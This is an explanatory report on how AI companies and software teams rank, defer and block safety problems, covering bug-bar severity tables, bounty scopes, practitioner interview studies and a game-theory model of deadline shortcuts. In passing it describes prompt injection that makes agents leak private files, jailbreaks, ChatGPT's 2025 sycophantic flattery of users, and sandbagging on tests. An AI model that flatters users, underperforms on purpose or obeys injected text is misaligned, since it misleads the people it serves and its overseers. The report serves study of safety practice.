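# How engineers at AI companies triage and deprioritize safety problems

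## How a safety problem is reported, ranked and decided

Triage at an AI company means sorting reported safety problems into four groups: fix now, fix later, watch or drop. A safety problem can be any way a model, or the product built around it, might hurt someone. For example, a chatbot may give usable advice on making a nerve agent, encourage a user's suicidal thoughts, or send a customer's private files to a stranger because someone hid an instruction in a web page. Staff and outsiders find such problems before and after a release, and engineers can rarely fix them all by the planned release date, so someone has to choose among them. Companies publish parts of the procedure, such as severity tables, lists of tests and rules on who may approve a release, but they make most of the decisions in bug trackers, chat channels and meetings that outsiders never see.

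### From discovery to decision

In the stolen-files example, an AI agent (a model that can browse, click and send messages for its user) follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The problem might turn up in an evaluation, which is a repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves, or in red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. If the product is already live, the first sign may be a user's complaint or an alert from automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds notices from regulators or the press, and escalation by employees, which means taking a concern to someone with more authority.

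If customers already have the product, the report usually goes to the engineer on call for live faults, who may be able to switch off a feature or restore the previous version. If they don't, the researcher who found the flaw reproduces it and writes it up, and a safety reviewer judges how bad it is. A product manager, who is responsible for the features and the launch date, then weighs the repair against the team's other commitments. An executive gets involved when the reviewer and product manager disagree, or when the company would have to ship with the flaw unfixed. Titles vary by company, and in a small team one person may hold several of these jobs.

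OpenAI's framework only outlines how the company handles incidents. A response plan sets out how staff determine whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Investigators then look for the root cause, scope and impact. The framework does not give the severity levels.

OpenAI has published more about who decides on the most serious risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. Staff send test results to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others, but it can't stop a release on its own. The chief executive or a designee makes every final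 decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse these decisions. Many routine updates skip this review because the framework covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its rules.

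Sometimes a company both discovers a safety problem and decides what to do about it internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. It built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

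### Severity and priority

Severity is how much harm a problem could do, and priority is how soon the team will work on it. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, uses a bug's severity as one input when setting its priority, which indicates the release cycle that should include the fix. P1 means the current cycle, P2 means the next one or the one after, and P3 means the backlog. P5 means Mozilla won't fix the bug but will accept a patch from someone else.

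Google's Chrome team attaches deadlines to its top two bug priority labels. Byers (2026) explained the labels to the browser's developers in *Bulk bug reprioritization and SLOs*. A P0 bug is an emergency and should be fixed within a week. A P1 bug is urgent and should be fixed within four weeks. P2 bugs have no deadline. Nobody is working on P3 or P4 bugs, though the team still hopes to get to the P3s. Very severe flaws normally get a high priority. Under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, the worst vulnerabilities receive P0, and the team aims to get a patch to all users in under 30 days.

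Byers wrote because so many old bugs were marked urgent that the ones needing attention got lost among them. The Chrome leads decided to move every P1 bug from before 2026 down to P2 at once, except vulnerabilities and privacy issues. Byers asked engineers who couldn't fix bugs within the four-week deadline to "not lie to others by marking them P1". The move changed how soon anyone promised to fix the bugs, but not how harmful they were.

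A launch-blocking problem or failed test stops a release until someone resolves it. Chrome uses the label ReleaseBlock for new faults that have not yet reached the stable version, and the default response is to find and undo the change that caused the fault. The Chrome leads also have tools for reviewing every bug from which someone later removed the label. Similar tools would give an AI company a record of each safety block that someone lifted.

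### What could stop a ChatGPT update in May 2025

On May 2, 2025, a week after releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which lists the checks that a new version goes through. The table below is based on that list.

| Check | What staff look at | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks: maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | A proxy for how useful the model is; no stated power to block |
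| Spot checks ("vibe checks") | Experienced model designers use the model and judge how it behaves | Advisory |
| Safety evaluations for misuse | Direct harm by a malicious user | Blocking |
| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | Whether the model invents facts or misleads | Mostly tracked progress |
| Frontier risk tests | Whether a potentially frontier model could help with, say, cyberattacks or bioweapons | Part of the safety check |
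| Red teaming | Weaknesses in frontier models and risky new products | Part of the safety check |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | Evidence for the final decision |

OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but did not say plainly whether a poor result could stop a launch. The tests that could most clearly block a launch were therefore those for one kind of harm, a bad actor using the model against someone else. Problems in which the model itself misled an ordinary user mostly fell into the "watch" group.

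OpenAI pledged to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as launch-blocking from then on. It said it would block launches based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B tests looked good. There is still a case for using a new test only to track progress at first. Staff may not yet know what score should count as a failure, and an erratic test that can block launches would delay sound releases as well as bad ones.

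By November 2026, OpenAI described checks that take place well before launch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the work into research, where staff contain models in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, where they test alignment and monitor behaviour closely; and external deployment. Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

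### Which flaws get a rating

Microsoft rates security flaws using a table it calls the "bug bar". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the table to flaws that arise from using AI. In the current version, Microsoft rates these flaws from Critical to Low. Hijacking an agent is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data without any action by the victim, and Important if the victim has to click something. Stealing a confidential model is also Critical. Extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, does not count as a vulnerability.

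Microsoft treats reports of harmful content differently, marking them only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". Its list of concerns includes encouragement of self-harm, help with chemical weapons, unfair treatment of protected groups and bad language. A reviewer can consider context, but the published table provides no way to rank encouragement of self-harm above bad language.

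Bug bounties, under which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, make a similar distinction. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not qualify as security flaws. It covers hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Flaws outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These conditions favour problems that can be reproduced reliably and have a specific fix. A hijack that works 30% of the time does not qualify, though an attacker who tried it on a thousand agents could expect about 300 successes. There may also be no discrete remedy for a chatbot that gradually weakens a lonely user's judgement.

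In October 2025, Google directed reports of harmful content to the feedback function inside each product rather than to its new reward programme (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues among the programme's exclusions, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds hallucinations. The programme covers attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so the effect of an attack seems to matter more than its method.

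In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its public bug bounty and gives researchers a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic was working at the time on a general fix for flaws that let commands run without a permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. In the same policy, it warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of these flaws as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

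A company may still work on a problem that it excludes from its public bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic both run private programmes for universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for one that defeats its biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invite-only scheme. Kotsovinos and Flynn also have a practical reason for their rule: the feedback function records the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose a behaviour and retrain the model. Engineers can often fix a leak by patching code, but a bad answer may have no single line to patch. Still, a report sent through the feedback function gets no public severity rating or reward, and outsiders have little information for checking what became of it.

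Many vendors say less than these four. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) counted 46 that clarify how they treat AI flaws, 115 that do not address the subject and 103 that have restrictive policies. It also compared the policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic publications, and found that bounty rules lagged behind both.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the first score is zero, the rating is zero. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak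 that let a model find the vulnerability at that time would have counted as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

### A worked example of ranking

All the figures in this example are invented. On a Tuesday, a team has three open problems in a chatbot it plans to release on Friday. The team scores the harm of each problem from 0 to 100, estimates the likelihood that the harm will occur in the first month, and multiplies the two to get a rough expected harm.

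| Problem | Harm | Likelihood | Harm × likelihood | Time to a first test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chats reinforce a troubled user's delusions | 80 | 0.50 | 40 | 3 weeks |
| Hidden text makes the agent send out private files | 90 | 0.20 | 18 | 2 days |
| The chatbot swears when users provoke it | 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 1 hour |

If the team ranks the three problems by expected harm, the delusions come first, then the files, then the swearing. If it ranks them by what it can measure before Friday, the swearing comes first, the files come second, and the delusions drop off that week's list. Nobody has judged the delusions harmless, but the team leaves them off because they are the only problem without a test result when the release meeting starts.

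An engineer could fairly object that the 0.50 is a guess. The delusions rank first only if their likelihood is above 0.225 (18 divided by 80), and they rank last, below the swearing, if it is under about 0.056. But uncertainty about the likelihood is a poor reason to rank them last. If the team considers every value from 0.05 to 0.50 equally likely, the average is 0.275 and the score is 22, still the highest of the three.

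Formal rules can also require that a risk be measurable. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It puts some capabilities that don't meet these criteria on a research list instead. In April 2025 that list included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and undermining safeguards.

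### How outsiders learn of these decisions

Knowledge of how companies make such choices comes mainly from six kinds of evidence:

- interviews, in which researchers ask staff how their teams work, often with a promise of anonymity;
- surveys, in which a larger number of people answer the same set of questions;
- postmortems, which are written accounts, after a failure, of what happened and why;
- leaks, in which someone passes internal documents or messages to outsiders without permission;
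- sworn testimony, which a witness gives under oath to a court or a legislature;
- court filings, in which the parties to a case set out their claims and attach exhibits.

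## What practitioners tell interviewers about safety work and launches

Interviews give outsiders their closest look at how companies triage safety problems before a launch. Researchers have mostly spoken to responsible AI staff, who work to find and reduce harms from AI products, usually from outside the product team. Their answers are self-reports, and nobody has compared them with records of what their companies did. But since 2019, separate research groups have heard similar accounts, in which colleagues agree that a problem matters but the product ships without a fix.

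### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 interviews, most with current or former responsible AI staff and four with machine learning staff who had no such role. Their employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand workers. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined. They also spent about 40 hours at industry talks and webinars in 2022. From the interviews and talks, they identified three barriers to safety work: launches, metrics and reorganizations.

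Executives set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how their teams spent the time until then. A safety fix takes some of that time, and may also need money for a new dataset or people to relabel an old one. Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when any large change would delay the launch. Sam (the study uses pseudonyms), who had worked at a large technology company, recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," without any hostility. Reviews at the design stage went better because a team could still change direction easily. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the responsible AI team if that meant getting in the way of someone's launch.

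Siva, a director on the product side, saw no such problem. He said he had never needed the company's fairness team because each team had its own standards and every launch went through a review. In his view, ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. However, academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Metrics also discouraged safety fixes, though less visibly. Companies of this kind set priorities using a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, which staff call North Star metrics. Teams have quarterly goals tied to these numbers, and promotions depend on them. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from engagement. His team studied whether friction (small obstacles that slow users down) would make the company's AI products more responsible. To persuade the company, the team had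 to show that harm linked to the platform would cost it more than the lost engagement. James saw no evidence strong enough to show this during his internship, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

An invented example shows why such evidence is hard to get. Suppose a fix would cut daily use by 1% and prevent serious harm to one user in 100,000. If the company gives the fix to 100,000 people in an A/B test, it can see the drop in use within days. But the test would prevent only one case of harm on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The chart at the launch meeting therefore shows the drop in use but not the benefit, even if the benefit far outweighs it.

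Some engineers were willing to act and asked what fairness score to aim for, 80% or 85%. Responsible AI staff often had no good answer. Other teams feared that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often heard this concern but had not seen a fix reduce accuracy.

Reorganizations also disrupted responsible AI work. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. Responsible AI staff depend heavily on personal relationships, so a reorganization can hurt them more than it would a team with formal power to approve launches. The evidence for this barrier is thinner, though. Several interviewees complained of constant reorganizations, but the most detailed account comes from one intern, and Ali and colleagues partly infer the harm to relationships from what other people told them.

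### Decoupling and persuasion

Ali and colleagues call the overall pattern decoupling, which means a gap between an organization's stated policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who wrote in 1977 about organizations that adopt formal structures to look legitimate. A school principal, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. An AI company has the same gap if it publishes a fairness principle but never tests for fairness.

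Decoupling is harder to spot when a company reviews every product, files the results and launches just as it would have anyway. Two scholars of organizations, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, argued in 2012 that this form of decoupling was becoming more common. Critics now treat an ignored policy as a moral failure, so organizations carry their policies out, but the policies may not achieve anything, especially where results are hard to measure.

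*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) includes an interview with an applied scientist who joined a major product launch to help reduce its harms. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but the scientist was told that the product would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Staff who can't stop a launch have to persuade the people who can. Kate, one of Ali's interviewees, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Dave tried to find out who on a team had the most influence and made sure that person was in the room when he presented results. Ayesha said she constantly calculated how often she could message engineers before they tired of her. Staff put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those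 that didn't. Two equally severe problems could therefore get different priorities depending on how receptive the product manager was.

Responsible AI staff had even less standing a few years earlier. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven of them did responsible AI work outside their official job, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go live. Volunteers struggled to get credit for this work in their performance reviews. Companies most often acted because of catastrophic media attention, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

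Rakova and colleagues also ran a conference workshop on possible remedies. Several groups there wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to have a veto that no other consideration could override. People with such a veto would depend less on persuading others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had no such veto under the April 2025 framework.

### What gets a fix into a release

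By 2023 some companies had turned informal requests into required steps. Between February and July of that year, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight companies, most of which sold business software or ran social media. At the better-organized companies, teams now had to pass a responsible AI review before release, alongside privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Reviewers required essential changes before release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer. Four interviewees described schedules that spread fixes over several releases.

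These schedules amount to triage into "fix now" and "fix later", a sensible response to a list of problems too long for one release. But product teams worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, and they tended to keep postponing safety work that took longer or that nobody had written into those goals. Teams also preferred quick patches to repairs of the underlying model or data. One company, for example, added a blocklist before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems.

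Much of the most striking testimony in this study comes from one person, the applied scientist with the three-month deadline. This scientist also estimated that product teams choose quick patches nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff are not involved, and was one of two people who said that certain faults in generative AI products, which later dominated the news, were known before release. Yet the scientist also thought product managers should make the final decision, because they have to weigh usefulness and cost as well.

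Citing legal risk was the most reliable way to get a product team to act. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix hurt the product and addressed no legal risk in the near or medium term, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Staff could also get results by presenting a harm as a quality problem, or by waiting for a public crisis. Harms to small groups of users tended to get low priority, because fixing them would not improve the main metrics. The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to the work that gets done under these conditions, and plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

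Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had worked in getting companies to prioritize responsible AI. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned the law. Good press seemed to matter little. Nine said a measure was far more likely to go ahead if it was easy. One said the responsible AI team tried to be a steering wheel rather than a gate, because a team that kept saying "stop" would be ignored.

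One interviewee's company was working on responsible AI but avoided anything visible for fear that journalists would find fault with it. The arrival of generative AI made more people aware of possible harms, but at many of these companies enthusiasm for building products grew faster.

Privacy is a useful comparison because, unlike most AI harms at the time, it already had strong laws behind it. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies who had worked on privacy in consumer AI products. They counted how many people raised each motive:

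| What encouraged privacy work | People (of 35) | What discouraged it | People (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and company policy | 19 | Features and user experience came first | 9 |
| Business advantage or client concerns | 9 | Conflict with business goals | 7 |
| Personal sense of responsibility | 5 | Possible loss of model performance | 7 |
| | | Career incentives | 7 |
| | | Compliance treated as enough | 6 |
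| | | Little privacy education | 6 |
| | | Another team owned privacy | 5 |

The counts show who brought up a subject in conversation, so someone who didn't mention career incentives may still have felt them. But many more people mentioned the law than personal conviction, which matches what the fairness staff said.

When a lead designer argued for more privacy, colleagues replied that the product was already compliant, so there was nothing to discuss. One engineer said managers always rewarded staff for delivering on time and as fast as possible, which made privacy an afterthought. Another interviewee said people who did privacy properly finished less work and were promoted more slowly.

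In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali and colleagues argued that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritize ethical issues and could protect the staff who raise them. The privacy interviews suggest that regulation would lead companies to ship more fixes, but mainly those named in the rules. Some of Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees also warned that a blanket rule can add work on low-risk products and confuse teams whose product it doesn't suit.

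### What engineers mean by "safety"

Most engineers who put AI into products build on models that other companies trained. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 of these developers, most of whom they found through Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They surveyed another 86 through Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms that draws largely on news coverage, under the concerns that the interviewees had raised.

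When the interviewers began with an open question about "AI safety", developers answered with faults in their own products. One listed jailbreaks, data theft, serious bugs in code copied from a model, racist output and hallucination. Another said that safety meant privacy and whether the source documents supported a response. The interviewers reinforced this focus by steering the conversation back to direct technical harm when someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. The opening answers are therefore better evidence of what developers mean by safety than the interviews as a whole.

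In the survey, developers rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to address each concern. The table lists the concerns from highest rated to lowest.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average rating in the survey | Share of the 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or sensitive content in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
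| Bad or sensitive content in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe storage or handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The shares total more than 100% because one incident can involve several concerns. Each of the four concerns about data appears in less than 8% of incidents, while each of the other four appears in more than a quarter. Irresponsible or unintended use has the lowest rating, though it appears in nearly a third of incidents. A typical case is a company that lets software decide whom to lay off without a person checking the decision.

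Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to misuse. That interpretation calls for caution because news reports rarely trace a harm back to training data, so the database probably undercounts data problems. It also contains many more computer vision systems, such as those in self-driving cars, than the survey respondents worked on. And the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is only 0.35 points. The respondents could rate almost everything very important, but a team with two weeks left has to choose which problems to work on.

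On a scale of 1 to 4, developers rated how often they retrained or adjusted a system at 3.24 when the model itself behaved badly and 2.98 when the concern was misuse. The difference is statistically significant but modest. In the interviews, 14 of the 16 said they tested for failures, but only five said they looked into a model's background before using it, and three examined the data. Half relied on other companies to follow good practice.

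Developers elsewhere may not have a separate category for safety. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 practitioners from 15 companies in five countries about nine qualities of a model: correctness, robustness, efficiency, fairness, explainability, privacy, scalability, deployability and maintainability. They then surveyed 50 others to check the findings. Practitioners' priorities depended on the product, and in real-time applications they put efficiency ahead of correctness. Scalability and deployability had become lower priorities because the computing platform now handled them.

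Safety and security are not among the nine categories. The researchers placed both under robustness, a model's ability to cope with unexpected input or attack, because no safety or security issue raised in the interviews needed its own category. In the survey, 43 of the 50 respondents agreed that the list covered their main concerns without overlap. The list may be adequate for fraud detection, advertising and similar systems, which many of the interviewees worked on. It would be a poor list for a companion chatbot, which could be correct, robust and fast and still keep a lonely teenager talking until four in the morning.

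How a team defines safety affects how it triages problems. If safety means faults in the product, the team can treat it like other quality work by writing tests and fixing whatever fails. This approach suits hallucinations and data leaks. But tests don't catch a harm that comes from how people use a working product, so it can drop off the team's list, as the delusions did in the earlier worked example. The developer can also plausibly regard such a harm as the customer's responsibility.

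### What has changed since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, reviewing 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of this kind. They found real improvement. Practitioners are more aware of possible harms, the work has become more professional and routine, and companies use toolkits and guidelines more. So the volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues met in 2019 are probably less typical today.

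The need to win organizational support has lasted longer. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often still lack the training and backing to do the work well, and that the tools rarely fit their particular products. Gao's survey gives a similar impression. Of 11 possible obstacles to preventing AI failures, respondents agreed most strongly that they lacked people and that models were poorly documented.

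The research has changed less. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, two used controlled experiments, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia, so this literature contains little about how Chinese developers make these decisions.

Studies with identified staff of frontier AI companies, those developing the most capable models, are especially scarce. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is one exception. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the interviews were about that subject,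 so they were already thinking about it. Even so, these researchers and Gao's developers use the word "safety" for very different problems, and a company that employs both kinds of people will have to decide how to prioritize problems as different as hallucinated citations and the loss of control over its own research.

Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. In 10 interviews, people mentioned financial pressure to release. A startup founder said that the large companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and that "Holding a model back is expensive". In 12 interviews, people gave a commercial reason to keep such a model internal, which was that releasing it would help competitors. These were forecasts, not accounts of how anyone handled a particular safety problem. But they point to a limitation of the older studies, nearly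 all of which assume that companies make the key decision at public launch. If a company uses its strongest model internally first, a review that begins shortly before launch comes too late to catch problems before the model is in use.

### Bad incentives, missing tests or sensible ranking

The same interviews support different explanations of why fixes are delayed. The most common is incentives. Staff earn promotion for shipping, the product manager is responsible for the launch date, and the people harmed are often not the customers paying for the product. This explains why a lawyer can get a problem fixed when a researcher with the same evidence has failed, since ignoring the lawyer may cost the company money.

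Incentives don't fully explain why ethical concerns get postponed, according to Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who build, evaluate or govern AI systems against human trafficking. The interviewees came from law enforcement, research, business and survivor support. They broadly shared a commitment to ending exploitation, yet some ethical concerns still got reduced or postponed during development. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that a person's profession and institution affect which problems they recognize in the first place. An investigator looking at a risk score may ask whether it will help find traffickers. Someone who supports survivors may instead ask what happens to a person it wrongly flags, and higher pay for safety work would not make either of them notice the other's problem.

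Teams may also leave safety problems unfixed because they lack good tests. In Gao's survey, respondents agreed least with the statement that preventing failures meant giving up performance, and more strongly with complaints about missing benchmarks and monitoring. If they are right, many teams would fix more problems if they knew how to measure them. Yet one of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had seen a fairness metric added to the company's A/B testing platform, where every team could see it. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," this person said. A test helps most when somebody has to respond to a bad result, and making the test launch-blocking creates that requirement.

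Product managers may also often rank problems correctly. They have more problems than time, many of the harms are speculative, and a limited release may teach them more about real use than another month of discussion. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees approved of launching a product as openly experimental, because everyone would expect mistakes. Several others did not want to make the final decision and saw their job as giving good information to those who did.

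The reports of known faults that later made the news are weak evidence against this view, because those faults were picked out in hindsight and nobody has counted the known faults that shipped and hurt no one. To judge the ranking fairly, a researcher would need a company's full list of open problems on launch day, with the severity and priority of each, and a record of what happened afterwards. The schedules for later fixes that four of Ahlawat's interviewees described would be a good place to start. If most of those fixes arrived on time, postponement was a reasonable decision, but if most never arrived, it amounted to dropping the problems.

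## What software research shows about quality under deadlines

In interviews, staff at AI companies often blame launch dates for safety problems that go unfixed. For decades, researchers have used experiments, project records and game theory to study whether tight deadlines make ordinary software worse. They mostly find that people under time pressure get more done per hour but do it less well. However, several studies found no loss of quality, and one well-known theory predicts that very tight deadlines can improve it.

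### Austin's theory of shortcuts

Robert Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modelled developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his examples, a team installing software in a new factory. The team fell behind and met its deadline by taking a shortcut. Its members knew the shortcut would eventually crash the system, but by then their role would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

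In the model, two developers work for the same manager. Call them Ana and Ben. Each has the same chance, p, of getting an unrealistic deadline, and neither knows what deadline the other has. With a realistic deadline they do good work on time. With an unrealistic one, they must either ask for more time or take a shortcut. The manager can't detect shortcuts, so Ana doesn't risk being caught. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the costs she does face:

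- If Ana asks for more time while Ben appears to be on schedule, she looks bad and pays a career penalty, C.
- If Ana takes a shortcut, the poor quality hurts the company's reputation, which costs both her and Ben a penalty, Q1. If both take shortcuts, each pays Q2, which is larger than Q1 but smaller than C.

Assume that Ben always asks for more time when he needs it. He then appears to be on schedule only when his deadline is realistic, which has a probability of 1 − p. Ana does at least as well by asking for more time if

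(1 − p) × C ≤ Q1

Here is the condition with invented penalties of C = 10 and Q1 = 3. The last column assumes that Ben reasons the same way Ana does.

| Chance that a deadline is unrealistic (p) | Expected career penalty for asking for time | Penalty for a shortcut | Ana's choice | Share of all tasks with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | Shortcut | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Shortcut | 50% |
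| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | Ask for time | 0% |

Ana's choice changes at p = 0.7, where her two options are equally bad for her. Above that point, almost everyone misses deadlines, so missing one carries no stigma.

The table also shows why extra time doesn't always protect quality. Adding slack to every deadline lowers p by making unrealistic deadlines rarer. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.2, shortcuts become less common but don't disappear, because missing an unrealistic deadline now makes a developer stand out more. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.5, developers start taking shortcuts that they didn't take before.

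Very tight deadlines may also fail, even in theory. If Ben always takes shortcuts, he always appears to be on schedule, so Ana loses the full 10 points if she asks for more time, however unrealistic the deadlines are. Two developers who expect shortcuts from each other can therefore keep taking them at p = 0.8. Austin's prediction depends on the two settling on the outcome that is better for both.

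Managers could also reduce the career penalty. If C falls from 10 to 5, Ana starts asking for time at p = 0.4 instead of 0.7. Derek Jones, who writes the software research blog *The Shape of Code*, warns that developers might then ask for more time whether or not they needed it. He suggests regular code reviews, which could expose a lone shortcut. He sees no practical use for the model, though, because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties. According to INFORMS, Austin advised keeping two sets of dates, with slack in the planning estimates and less time in the targets given to developers.

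### Two experiments on the theory

Basten and colleagues ran the first laboratory tests of the model. In a decision experiment, 48 students played in pairs for 24 rounds, then changed partners for another 24. They earned points each round, minus penalties of C = 4, Q1 = 2 and Q2 = 3, and exchanged the points for money at the end. With those penalties, the theory predicts no shortcuts once p reaches 0.5. In a programming experiment with the same penalties, 124 other students had to complete small web-page tasks over 11 rounds.

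| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Students asked for time (share of unrealistic deadlines) | Shortcuts per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 0.4 | 25% | 30 |
| Decisions only | 0.6 | 58% | 25 |
| Decisions only | 0.75 | 56% | 33 |
| Decisions only | 0.9 | 79% | 19 |
| Programming | 0.4 | 43% | 26 |
| Programming | 0.5 | 55% | 24 |
| Programming | 0.7 | 63% | 27 |
| Programming | 0.9 | 60% | 36 |

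Students facing an unrealistic deadline were more willing to ask for time when such deadlines were common, as Austin expected. Basten and colleagues concluded that time pressure "can be software engineering's best friend". But the people who use the software would care about the total number of shortcuts. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows that students in the programming experiment took 36 shortcuts per 100 tasks at p = 0.9, against 26 at p = 0.4. The total was higher because they faced twice as many unrealistic deadlines, even though they handled each one more honestly.

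The programming result is also statistically weaker. When Basten and colleagues compared pairs of students instead of single decisions, they found no significant trend. The students also stood to earn less than 21 euros each, so the experiments can't show what a developer would do with a promotion at stake.

### What happens to speed and quality

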